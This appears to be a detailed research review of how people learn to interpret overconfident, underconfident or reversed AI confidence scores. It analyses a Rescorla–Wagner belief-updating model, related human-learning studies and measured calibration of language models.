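An AUC of 0.998 is far above what language models usually achieve. In their earlier paper, Li and Steyvers found that AUC varied widely across 102 versions of open language models on standard tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that on some sets of questions, an AI's confidence when it is right overlaps heavily with its confidence when it is wrong.

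Noisy scores limit how well a perfect reader can do and also make the bias harder to notice. In *Learning to Trust*, an overconfident "60%" was right 1% of the time, so about three such answers are typically enough to make the true rate ten times as plausible as the stated one. The overconfident system in this report's first table is right 36% of the time when it states 60%, so a user would need about 20 answers at that level, and the outcome of each, to reach the same ratio. Other levels might require even more.

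Real users would also have to keep paying attention to the outcomes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer they learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

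People may still have learned something in the two thirds of cases where they left their rating unchanged. Someone whose belief rises from 70% to 71% may not bother to move a slider, and participants were rating the AI's overall accuracy, not what a confidence score meant. But Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their rating when an outcome was further from what they had expected. Participants in *Learning to Trust* saw many such surprises, because an overconfident "60%" was wrong almost every time. A milder bias would produce fewer surprises, so people might take longer to correct for it.

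Li and Steyvers tested only one size of bias in each direction, in a single session. They don't know whether people would remember the correction a week later, or carry it over to another task or another AI. Participants also had little money at stake, since going from 55% to 87% correct over 50 trials would earn an extra 16 cents. People with more at stake might learn faster or fall back on their own judgement sooner.

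There doesn't appear to be a direct replication yet. MathPsych's conference programme, *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), lists a July 2026 talk on the work, but the talk's summary describes the same 200 participants.

Li and Steyvers expect the instant feedback in their study to be the limitation that matters. A doctor who overrules an AI's diagnosis may wait months to find out who was right, and by then may not remember whether the AI's stated confidence was 60% or 90%.

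## What updating rule describes the learning, and how close does it bring people to the right mapping?

A rule with two adjustable numbers reproduces most of the learning in *Learning to Trust*. One number represents how much a person trusts the AI in general, and the other represents how much weight they give its confidence score. After each outcome, both change in proportion to the prediction error. The fitted numbers imply that by the 50th trial, people had moved their acceptance threshold by about 0.8 log-odds units to correct for a bias of one unit. It is less certain that people learn this way, because Li and Steyvers didn't fit any competing rule to the same choices.

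### Two numbers instead of a tally

Someone could learn what an AI's scores mean by keeping a separate record for "60%", "70%" and so on. That would be slow, since an answer marked 60% would reveal nothing about answers marked 70%. Li and Steyvers assume that people instead use a straight line in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right. The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, the person's log-odds when the AI states 50%. The slope $w$ is confidence sensitivity, or how strongly the person's belief depends on the stated confidence.

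Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes every score at face value. If an AI's scores are one unit of log-odds too high, as in this report's first table, the right values are $b=-1$ and $w=1$. A person with $w=0$ ignores the scores, and one with a negative $w$ trusts the AI less as its score rises.

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants began with an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69, which means they trusted the AI a little too much overall and responded too weakly to differences between its scores. Before any feedback, a typical participant gave a 65% chance of being correct to an answer the AI marked 50%, 89% to one marked 90%, and 29% to one marked 10%.

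The model helps explain why people did so badly at first, even with the standard AI. In the model, someone who thinks an answer is 65% likely to be right calls it "Correct" 65% of the time. A person with the average starting values would judge about 65% of the standard AI's answers correctly, close to the 62% that participants managed in the first ten trials.

### One trial at a time

After each trial the person learns whether the AI was right ($g=1$) or wrong ($g=0$). The prediction error is $\delta = g - v$, and the two numbers change as follows:

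$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning in animals. The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the steps, and each has one value for trials when the AI was right and another for trials when it was wrong. These four rates and the starting values of $b$ and $w$ make six numbers for each participant.

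Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees an answer marked 90%, and it is wrong. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the participant's belief was 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 in log-odds, or 89%. The prediction error is −0.89.

In the overconfident group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$. Baseline trust therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.89, from 0.60 to 0.19. Confidence sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20, from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, the participant gives it an 82% chance of being right.

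The same mistake also changes the participant's beliefs about other scores. Their belief about answers marked 50% drops from 65% to 55%, a bigger fall in percentage points than at 90%. Someone who kept a separate tally for each score would have changed only the one for 90%.

But a mistake like this almost never happened in the experiment, because the overconfident AI was nearly always right when it stated 90%. A wrong answer marked 60% was far more common. It would lower $b$ from 0.60 to 0.27 but barely change $w$, because the log-odds of 60% are only 0.41. The belief that an answer marked 60% is correct would fall from 71% to 63%.

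Suppose the next answer is marked 90% and is right. The participant had put the chance of this at about 85%, so the prediction error is only 0.15. But $w$ still rises from 0.68 to 0.85, because the overconfident group's learning rate for $w$ after a right answer was 0.55 and the log-odds of 90% are large. These two ordinary trials, the first reducing the participant's trust in the AI and the second increasing their attention to its scores, would move their acceptance threshold from 30% to 41%.

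### The link to logistic regression

The rule is more than a convenient description, because statisticians use almost the same one to fit a curve to yes-or-no data. In logistic regression, the penalty for a single prediction is the cross-entropy, which is small when the prediction gave a high probability to what happened:

$$\ell = -g\log v - (1-g)\log(1-v)$$

Because $v$ depends on $b$ and $w$ through the log-odds line, the slope of the penalty in each direction is simple:

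$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = v-g = -\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A small step against these slopes reduces the penalty. If both numbers and both outcomes share a single learning rate, that step is exactly the Rescorla–Wagner update above. The person would then be doing logistic regression "online", adjusting the curve after each trial without storing the earlier ones.

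This learner could in principle find the right mapping for every AI in the experiment. In the earlier model of the scores, the true log-odds that the AI was right were a linear function of the stated log-odds, with a slope of 8. The intercept was 0 for the standard AI, −8 for the overconfident one and +8 for the underconfident one. With small enough steps and enough trials, $b$ and $w$ would end up close to those values.

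### How well the rule fits

The model's predictions matched participants' judgements on 75% of trials. Its McFadden pseudo-R² was 0.45, where 0 means no better than tossing a coin and 1 means perfect prediction.

Beating chance is easy, though. A prediction that everyone in the three groups with monotone scores used the best threshold from the start, without learning, would match about 55% to 63% of judgements in the first ten trials and nearly 90% in the last ten. The model's 75% is an average over the whole session and includes the group with reversed confidence, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do show that the 75% is little evidence for the rule without the score of another plausible rule for comparison. Li and Steyvers also measured the fit on the same choices they had used to estimate the model, and didn't report a test on new ones.

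The better evidence is that the model reproduces the rise in accuracy in all four groups and the separate changes in how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The average values at the end of the session also imply that people in the overconfident group would accept about 94% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones, close to the 92% and 19% they accepted in the last ten trials.

### How far the acceptance threshold moved

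Li and Steyvers don't report acceptance thresholds, but each pair of values implies one. A person thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong when the believed log-odds are zero, which happens at a stated confidence $c^*$ given by

$$\log\frac{c^*}{1-c^*} = -\frac{b}{w}$$

The starting averages of 0.60 and 0.69 give a threshold of about 30%. The three groups' own starting values of $w$ ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, which would give a somewhat lower threshold. By trial 50, $w$ had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three groups. The thresholds in the table use a $w$ of 2.8.

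| Group | $b$ at trial 1 | $b$ at trial 50 | Threshold at trial 50 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.27 | 48% | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 | −1.9 | 66% | 73% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 | 2.5 | 29% | 27% |

These thresholds are rough, since dividing one group average by another doesn't give the average threshold of the group's members. But they suggest a different reading of what the underconfident group learned. Its baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5, which Li and Steyvers interpret as participants learning that the AI was more accurate than its scores implied. Yet the group's threshold hardly moved. Participants started out trusting the AI too much, and their threshold of about 30% happened to be close to the best threshold for this AI, 27%.

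The large rise in $b$ comes mostly from the steeper line. If $w$ had increased to 2.8 while $b$ stayed at 0.57, the threshold would have risen to 45%, so baseline trust had to rise just to keep the threshold where it was. The underconfident group did learn something, but mostly it learned to apply a suitable threshold more consistently. Neither its accuracy of 88% nor its much higher $b$ is good evidence that people can undo underconfidence from an unfavourable starting point.

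The overconfident group is the harder test, because its members had to move from about 30% to 73%. They reached 66%, a little over four fifths of the distance in log-odds. Someone who takes the scores at face value would start at 50%, and the group corrected about two thirds of the bias measured from that point.

The standard group is a better baseline because it shows where thresholds ended up when there was no bias to correct. In log-odds, its threshold ended at −0.10, compared with 0.68 for the overconfident group and −0.89 for the underconfident group. Those two groups therefore ended about 0.8 units from the standard group, in opposite directions, whereas a full correction would have put them one unit away.

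Participants' incomplete correction reduced their accuracy very little in this experiment. Because the scores were rounded, thresholds of 66% and 73% differ only for answers marked 70%, which were about 6% of the overconfident AI's answers. Accepting all of these answers instead of rejecting them would lower accuracy by about three percentage points.

The fitted line also gives a belief for each score. This table shows the average beliefs for the overconfident AI, using the starting values for the whole experiment and the group's values at trial 50.

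| Stated confidence | Belief at trial 1 | Belief at trial 50 | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | almost none |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | nearly all |

At trial 1, people's beliefs about the AI's chance of being right were badly wrong at confidence scores of 50% and 60%. By trial 50, 70% was the only score in the table for which their belief was on the wrong side of an even chance. Their belief at 60% was still far too high, but it was below even, so it correctly favored rejecting the answer.

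### Why the slope stopped short of 8

The final slopes of 2.7 to 2.9 are about a third of the correct value, so people appear to have been much less sure than they should have been about what the scores meant. Some of that gap is probably due to unfinished learning. Learning under this rule slows as beliefs improve, because expected outcomes produce small errors. For the overconfident group, a right answer marked 90% would raise $w$ by about 0.13 at the start of the session and by less than 0.02 at the end.

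However, the slope measures more than belief. Li and Steyvers treat $v$ both as what a person believes and as the chance that they press "Correct". Their model has no separate term for lapses of attention or random guessing, so inconsistent choices of any kind make the fitted slope shallower.

If a participant knew exactly what the standard AI's scores meant but guessed on 23% of trials, fitting the log-odds line to their choices would give a slope of about 1.8, even though their beliefs had the correct slope of 8. That guessing rate would account for the standard group's errors in the previous section. The real participants' slopes were higher than 1.8.

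The model can also make the opposite error and overstate a person's certainty. A person might have only a vague idea that answers marked 80% are usually right, and accept all of them because that is the better bet. The model would then assign that person a steep slope and nearly certain beliefs.

Li and Steyvers's measure of calibration has the same difficulty. It treats the share of answers that people judged "Correct" at each score as the accuracy they perceived. If the AI is right 70% of the time at some score, people earn the most money by accepting every answer with that score, but the measure then makes them look overconfident in the AI. The experiment gives good evidence about the score at which people switched from rejecting answers to accepting them, but researchers would have to ask people what probability they attached to "80%".

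### Do people learn more from the informative errors?

The biased groups' learning rates depended strongly on whether the AI had just been right or wrong.

| Group | $b$, AI right | $b$, AI wrong | $w$, AI right | $w$, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Li and Steyvers conclude that people give the most weight to the most informative errors. In their account, a highly confident mistake best reveals an overconfident AI, so people lose trust quickly when they see one. When a very confident answer turns out right, people learn that high scores deserve attention. The pattern is reversed with an underconfident AI. The standard and reversed groups had more even learning rates, which they attribute to right and wrong answers being about equally informative.

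The first part of this account doesn't fit the experiment well. Fewer than one in a hundred of the overconfident AI's answers was both wrong and marked with a confidence of 80% or more, so most participants would have seen no such answer in their 50 trials. The mistakes that lowered their trust mostly had confidence scores of 60% or less.

The low learning rates for $w$ may have a simpler explanation. The overconfident AI's wrong answers had scores centred on 50%, where the log-odds are zero. The update to $w$ multiplies the error by the log-odds, so these trials move $w$ very little at any learning rate.

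Any changes in $w$ tend to cancel out. At the starting values, with a learning rate of 0.55, a wrong answer marked 60% would lower $w$ by 0.16, but one marked 40% would raise it by 0.13. Participants' choices therefore contain little information about the learning rate. The model's prior assumptions put a typical rate at about 0.18, with a wide spread, and 0.05 is only about one standard deviation below that. Li and Steyvers give no margins of error for these group averages.

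The high learning rates for $w$ also follow from where the scores fell. For the overconfident AI, almost all the information about the slope came from right answers with high scores. People already expected those answers to be right, so the errors were small, and $w$ could climb from about 0.6 to 2.8 in 50 trials only if the learning rate was large. For the underconfident AI, the wrong answers had the scores far from 50%, so the high rate was for wrong answers instead.

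Under both this explanation and Li and Steyvers', the same trials are informative. The explanations differ on whether people gave those trials extra weight. A learner who treated every error alike would still learn more about the slope from scores far from 50%, because the slope update is multiplied by the log-odds. Fitting the model with equal learning rates for right and wrong answers, then checking whether it predicts choices any worse, could distinguish the two explanations. Li and Steyvers don't report that comparison.

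There are also general reasons to be cautious about unequal learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, studied people who chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Many experiments of this type had found that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Katahira had argued in 2018 that a habit of repeating one's last choice can look like this kind of unequal learning when the model fitted to the choices has no term for the habit.

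Sugawara and Katahira confirmed this in simulations. They then ran an experiment in two versions, with 143 people in each. One version showed only the outcome of the chosen option, and the other showed both outcomes. When they fitted a model without a term for repeating recent choices, the estimated learning rates were clearly unequal in both versions. When they added that term, the inequality disappeared. In two older datasets where other researchers had reported unequal rates, the inequality remained in one but not the other.

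Li and Steyvers cite Katahira's 2018 paper when they introduce separate rates, but their model has no term for repeating a response. Some participants may well have tended to press the same button several times in a row, which could distort the rates for $b$. It is less clear how this habit could produce opposite patterns in the overconfident and underconfident groups, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

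Fixing people's starting expectations at the wrong value can also create a false asymmetry, but this is less of a concern here because Li and Steyvers estimated starting values for each participant. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) recommend this remedy in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*. They showed that wrong starting values distort the estimated learning rates, and in their simulations this could even reverse which of the two rates appeared larger.

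If the unequal rates are real, they have a cost. Consider a person who tracks a single score and adjusts only $b$. The belief settles where upward and downward steps balance, and with unequal rates that isn't the true probability $p$:

$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{right}}}{\alpha_{\text{wrong}}}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With the overconfident group's rates of 0.29 and 0.46, a person would eventually treat answers that are right 77% of the time as if they were right 68% of the time, and more practice wouldn't help. An error of this size would hardly matter in *Learning to Trust*, because the true probability jumped from near 0% to near 100% within a narrow range of scores. With an ordinary AI, the same error could make people reject useful answers long after they had learned to allow for the AI's bias.

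### Other rules that might explain the learning

People could improve at this task without forming any belief about probabilities, by remembering only an acceptance threshold and moving it after each mistake. Someone who accepts an answer marked 60% and then learns it was wrong would raise the threshold a little towards 60%, or past it.

Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, compared rules of this kind in a visual task. Ten people sorted tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories and saw the correct category after each one. In a second version, they set the dividing line themselves before each ellipse appeared, so the researchers could watch it move. Norton and colleagues fitted five rules:

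- An ideal Bayesian learner weighs every possible pair of category averages by the evidence so far.
- A simpler learner averages all the past examples of each category and puts the line halfway between the two averages.
- A moving-average learner does the same but gives recent examples more weight.
- An error-driven learner moves the line only after a mistake, by a fixed fraction of its distance from the ellipse.
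- A learner with very limited memory uses only the latest example of each category.

The moving average fitted best or tied for best for eight of the ten people in the ordinary version and six of the ten when they set the threshold themselves. The ideal Bayesian learner fitted worst for everyone. The error-driven rule fitted almost as well as the moving average, especially in the second version, so the two were somewhat hard to tell apart even in an experiment that recorded the threshold directly.

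A moving-average learner would do very well in *Learning to Trust*. They would remember the average score of the AI's right answers and of its wrong ones, and set the threshold halfway between. For the overconfident AI, those averages are 2 and 0 in log-odds, so the threshold would be 1, or 73%, which is exactly the best one. The method works equally well for the underconfident AI. It would also work for reversed scores, which many people failed to learn, so it can't fully describe what participants did.

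This learner would also be fast, judging about 95% of the AI's answers correctly on average after seeing just one right answer and one wrong one. Participants learned much more slowly than the information in the task allowed. The Rescorla–Wagner model can account for their slow start with a low initial $w$, but a moving-average model could also account for it if it included some random guessing at the beginning.

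The rules also make different predictions about how learning changes with experience. In the Rescorla–Wagner model the learning rate stays the same, so an unexpected failure on trial 50 changes a given belief as much as it would have on trial 1. A Bayesian learner who assumes the AI is stable would react less and less as evidence builds up.

Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues, in *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning*, report evidence that the learning rate falls in another kind of task. As people became more confident in what they had learned, they changed their beliefs less after feedback. If the same is true of learning about an AI, an experienced user would be slower to notice a change in its scores than a model with a fixed learning rate predicts.

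### When reported beliefs don't move

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a person's beliefs change at least slightly after every outcome. Participants in *Learning to Trust* only pressed "Correct" or "Wrong", so their choices can't show whether their beliefs changed this way. If some people ignored most outcomes and then suddenly worked out the pattern, the average over 50 people could still be a smooth curve.

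*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the original experiment whose reanalysis the previous section described. Participants did ten trials on each of three tasks, and the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants rated the AI's overall accuracy after each trial, so the experiment is closer to a test of how baseline trust changes.

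Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these ratings with those of a Bayesian learner who had the same starting beliefs. Before each task, participants had said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. From this the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their opening belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier trials, $n_0$. On trial $t$, the Bayesian learner moves by

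$$\Delta = \frac{g - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where $m$ is the belief before the trial and $g$ is again 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A person who starts at 60% with a belief worth ten imaginary trials should go up by 0.40/11, or 3.6 percentage points, if the first answer is right.

On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. Estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 of the Bayesian step, depending on how the researchers treated people whose answers about hypothetical outcomes didn't make sense. A natural interpretation is that everyone takes about half the Bayesian step.

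That probably doesn't describe what people reported. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, about two thirds of the reports didn't change at all, so the average of 0.49 mixes many zeros with some much larger movements. The reports that did change moved by 0.95 of the Bayesian step (95% interval 0.83 to 1.08).

The second figure includes only trials on which the slider moved. People may move a slider only when their belief has changed a lot, and leaving out the small changes raises the average. The figure therefore doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners whenever they pay attention. Biswas and colleagues treat it as a description of the reports and don't claim that it measures the underlying learning.

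They also fitted 18 rules to each person's ten reports in a task. Of the 13 rules that could generate a whole sequence of beliefs, the one in which the belief never changes best described 35.5% of the sequences. A rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news about the AI came second, at 26.1%. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single learning rate best described 4.3%, and the standard Bayesian rule 0.9%.

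Ten reports are too few to identify a rule reliably, so that ranking is only weak evidence against smooth updating. When the researchers simulated people who followed the two-rate rule, their method identified that rule only 40% of the time. It correctly identified simulated people who never changed their belief 60% of the time. The scoring also favours simpler rules, which gives an advantage to a rule with no parameters to estimate.

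Unchanged reports are compatible with the Rescorla–Wagner rule if beliefs changed too little to show up in them. They are harder to reconcile with the large learning rates in *Learning to Trust*, where one wrong answer at a score of 60% lowers a participant's belief about that score by about eight points under the fitted rule. If beliefs in the other experiment had moved by that much, many more of the reports should have changed. Either people learned faster in *Learning to Trust*, where the scores made the pattern unusually clear, or its smooth curve averages over people who changed their minds in larger, rarer jumps.

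Some of the people who never moved the slider seem to have missed a chance to make their reports more accurate. The average distance between the group's reports and the AI's real accuracy was about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Among people who changed at least one report, the average distance fell from about 31 points to 21. Those who never moved the slider had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else had.

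In the original experiment, people carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was completely different. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief about three points higher at the start of the next. A user's initial trust on a new kind of question, the starting value of $b$ in the log-odds line, may therefore partly reflect how well the AI did on an old one.

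### Learning how confident to be in oneself

People also seem to use prediction errors to adjust confidence in their own decisions. In *Learning to be confident*, Le Denmat, Desender and Verguts (2026) had people make repeated visual judgements and rate their confidence in each. Every few blocks, the feedback switched between mostly positive and mostly negative. Confidence rose gradually during the positive periods and fell during the negative ones, while performance stayed the same.

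A simple neural network that adjusted its confidence after each prediction error fitted the participants' confidence ratings well. This supports the model in *Learning to Trust*, because the participants rated their confidence directly and the ratings changed gradually. However, the feedback manipulation mainly raised or lowered confidence overall, which corresponds to a change in $b$. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people use prediction errors to learn $w$, which determines how differently they treat an AI's "60%" and "80%".

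## Why do many people fail when high confidence means the AI is probably wrong?

Many people stop believing a reversed confidence score but don't learn to treat high confidence as a sign that the answer is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, the group with reversed confidence correctly judged 42% of answers in the first ten trials and 69% in the last ten, while someone who read the scores perfectly would have reached 97%. The 69% average probably describes few people in the group, because a little over half learned the reversal well and most of the others seem to have ended up close to guessing.

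### Learners and non-learners

Participants began by following the score. In the first ten trials they accepted 68% of the AI's wrong answers, which mostly had high scores, and 51% of its right ones, which mostly had low scores. By the last ten trials they accepted 35% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Their d′ rose from about −0.4 to 1.0, still well below the overconfident group's 2.3.

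Li and Steyvers classed participants as learners if they correctly judged more than 60% of answers in trials 31 to 50. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The cut-off is lenient, because someone who guesses on all 20 trials has about a 13% chance of passing it. If the non-learners averaged 50%, the learners must have averaged about 84%, close to the other groups' 86% to 88%.

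In the fitted belief model, learners and non-learners started with similar positive slopes ($w$). By trial 50, the average slope was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners. The table converts these slopes into beliefs, using the whole group's final baseline trust of 0.45 because Li and Steyvers don't report it separately for learners and non-learners.

| Stated confidence | Learners' belief | Non-learners' belief | Actually right |
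|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 61% | nearly all |
| 30% | 91% | 61% | nearly all |
| 50% | 61% | 61% | half |
| 70% | 20% | 61% | almost none |
| 90% | 1% | 61% | almost none |

So the non-learners were ignoring the score rather than trusting it. They judged about 50% of answers correctly, whereas someone who trusted the score would have judged only 2% correctly. Reversing the score would have improved their accuracy by almost as much again.

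### Why the score seems useless along the way

A slope that moves gradually from positive to negative has to pass through zero. At that point, a person has stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI is right but hasn't yet learned to treat it as a sign that the AI is wrong, so they give every answer the same chance of being right, whatever the AI's stated confidence.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, though, nobody should stay at a slope of zero. For a person with that slope who gives every answer a 61% chance of being right, a wrong answer that the AI marked 73% produces a prediction error of −0.61. This lowers the slope because the log-odds of 73% are positive. A right answer marked 27% produces an error of +0.39, which also lowers the slope because the log-odds of 27% are negative. Nearly every trial lowers the slope.

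Starting from the wrong belief shouldn't be much of a handicap either. Suppose someone updates at a single rate, chosen so that the standard AI would raise their slope from 0.6 to 2.8 in 50 trials, roughly as it did in the standard group. With the reversed AI, the same person's slope would fall from 0.6 to −0.6 in fewer than ten trials, leaving them as well off as the standard group was at the start. A group of such people should have finished almost level with the standard group. The actual reversed-AI group finished 17 points behind, so something else must have held many of its members back.

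People may compare a few explanations of the score instead of adjusting a slope. In a typical trial, an answer marked 73% is wrong or one marked 27% is right. The chance of this is 27% if the scores are accurate, 50% if they are meaningless and the AI is right half the time, and nearly 100% if they are reversed as thoroughly as they were here.

A careful reasoner might start out thinking that the scores are ten times as likely to be accurate as meaningless, and a thousand times as likely to be accurate as reversed. After four typical trials, "meaningless" would become the best explanation, and after seven, "reversed" would. This person would also go through a period of thinking the score is useless, but it would last only about three trials.

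The non-learners were still at that stage after 50 trials. Perhaps they never considered that the score might be reversed, in which case no amount of evidence could have convinced them of it. Or they may have decided the score was useless, stopped looking at it, and so missed the pattern. Li and Steyvers didn't ask participants what they thought the score meant, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

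### Do the learning rates explain the failure?

Li and Steyvers attribute the split between learners and non-learners to how fast people changed their slopes. The learners' average learning rate for the slope, $w$, was 0.14 after the AI was right and 0.50 after it was wrong. The non-learners' rates were 0.04 and 0.015. If a person's slope and baseline trust were both 0.6, a wrong answer given with 73% confidence would lower the slope by about 0.38 at the learners' rate and about 0.01 at the non-learners'.

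These figures do little to explain the failure. Li and Steyvers grouped people by their accuracy late in the session, then compared learning rates estimated from the same choices. In their model, a person's final slope depends only on their starting slope, their learning rates and the trials they saw. If two people start with the same slope and one person's slope barely changes, that person's estimated learning rates will be lower, whatever the reason. Boredom, random button-pressing and never considering that high confidence might signal a wrong answer would all look like slow learning.

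Some of the non-learners would probably have failed with any AI. If close to 15% of people in the other groups failed to learn, people who would have failed anyway could make up to about a third of the non-learners in this group.

Learning rates for baseline trust didn't differ significantly between learners and non-learners. This is some evidence that the non-learners were still reacting to feedback and had trouble only with the confidence score. It is weak because the whole group had only about 50 people, and because the AI was right half the time, which left little to learn about its overall accuracy.

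A fairer test would estimate each person's learning rates from the first 25 trials and check whether those rates predict who succeeds in the last 25. If they did, slow updating would be a trait that existed before the failure, not just another description of it.

### Rising and falling relations

Psychologists studied a similar problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI. In a typical experiment, people see one quantity, such as the length of a line, predict another, and then learn the correct value. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed this research in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* and concluded that people learn much faster when the second quantity rises with the first than when it falls, and that they are slowest when the relation changes direction.

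Berndt Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people carry a ranked list of possible rules and try the most familiar first. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) summarises the five experiments behind this idea, which involved 140 students. Participants thought of a rising straight line most readily, then a falling one, and a U-shaped curve last. This order predicted how quickly they learned each kind of relation. They also reported trying the rules in this order when Brehmer asked which rule they were testing.

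Brehmer's account fits the split in the reversed group better than gradual adjustment does. People who try one rule at a time get almost no benefit from the evidence until they reach the right rule, when they can improve suddenly. A group of such people would contain some who read the score well and some who were guessing. Li and Steyvers report averages for learners and non-learners but not each person's slope, so it isn't clear how sharp the division was.

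Participants' starting beliefs may also have varied widely. Across the whole experiment, starting slopes had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8. If they were normally distributed, as in the model, about a third of people would have started with a negative slope. Some of the people who succeeded in the reversed group could therefore have distrusted high confidence from the start, although the learners' average starting slope was positive.

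The labels on the numbers also seem to matter. Busemeyer and colleagues found that people do worst when a label suggests the wrong direction, though they gradually adjust. In a 1975 experiment by Muchinsky and Dudycha, which Holzworth also summarises, students predicted a score from two numbers. With neutral labels, they did better when the relations were rising than when they were falling. When the numbers were labelled as an applicant's monthly debt and number of creditors, and the score as a credit score, they did about equally well with both. People expect more debt to mean worse credit, so a falling relation made sense to them.

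The word "confidence" suggests to people that a higher number is better. Li and Steyvers could have shown a second group the same reversed numbers under a neutral name, such as "signal", or under one that suggests higher numbers mean lower accuracy, such as "risk of error". If most of the failures had then disappeared, the label would be the main obstacle.

### Would more practice have been enough?

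If the fitted learning rates are right, the non-learners' slopes were still falling at trial 50. At those rates, a slope that starts at 0.6 falls by about 0.015 a trial at first and reaches zero after roughly 45 trials. Their final average slope of 0.01 may therefore have kept falling with more trials. At the same rates, the non-learners would need about 40 more trials to get above 60% accuracy and more than 200 to reach 80%.

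This projection assumes people were adjusting gradually. If they were instead trying one rule at a time, a non-learner might work out the reversal as early as trial 51, or never.

The older experiments disagree about whether practice is enough for people to learn a falling relation, where one quantity goes down as the other goes up. The 96 high-school students in Brehmer's 1973 study learned rising relations faster, but their final performance depended only on the strength of the correlation, which suggests that those with a falling relation caught up. Naylor and Clark (1968) gave nine groups of ten students 200 trials each, with correlations from −0.8 to +0.8. Students with negative correlations consistently followed the relation too weakly in their predictions, while those with positive correlations tended to follow it too strongly. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) found that students didn't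 learn to use two cues at once when both had negative correlations with the answer.

Most of these tasks were harder than reading the reversed AI's scores, because participants had to predict a number, often from a noisy cue, rather than choose between two options. Slovic's experiments in 1974 also suggest that the reversed AI should have been an easy case. Relations in which the answer falls as the cue rises became much easier to learn when Slovic removed the middle cue values. Those values had gone with middling answers, which fit a rising rule as well as a falling one. The reversed AI's answers were either right or wrong, with nothing in between, and it gave a confidence of 50% for only about 5% of them.

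Being told about the pattern may work better than practice. Earle (1973) found that people could learn from the task alone a rule in which one value rises with another, but couldn't use a rule in which one falls as the other rises until another person told them about its form. A useful follow-up would test how many of Li and Steyvers's non-learners would succeed after a single hint that high confidence might mean the AI was wrong.

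### How often are real scores reversed?

A full reversal like the one in the experiment, where the AUC was about 0.002, seems to be very rare in practice. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 language models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. Their AUCs ranged from 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6 down to 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model whose stated confidence was useless but not reversed.

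Other measurements also show that models are usually more likely to be right when they state higher confidence, though the relation can be weak. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives AUCs between 0.51 and 0.68 for the numerical confidence stated by models without extended reasoning on two sets of questions. Michael and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other models they tested.

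An apparent reversal can also come from a mistake in the analysis. The first version of Cacioli's paper described DeepSeek-R1 as catastrophically inverted on a different test, in which models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Cacioli later traced this result to a scoring error and withdrew the description. When the same model stated its confidence as a number, its AUC was 0.769.

Partial reversals are more plausible on particular kinds of question. Cacioli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had an AUC of 0.889 on applied and professional questions but 0.485, about chance, on natural science. Someone who learned to rely on its confidence in professional work would get no help from it in science. Reversing the science scores would raise the AUC only to 0.515, so it makes more sense to ignore them.

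Clearer reversals can occur when a question contains a misleading clue, which can make a model both wrong and confident. In Lee's deliberately misleading test with the formal-sounding teenager, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Trick questions and popular misconceptions might have the same effect.

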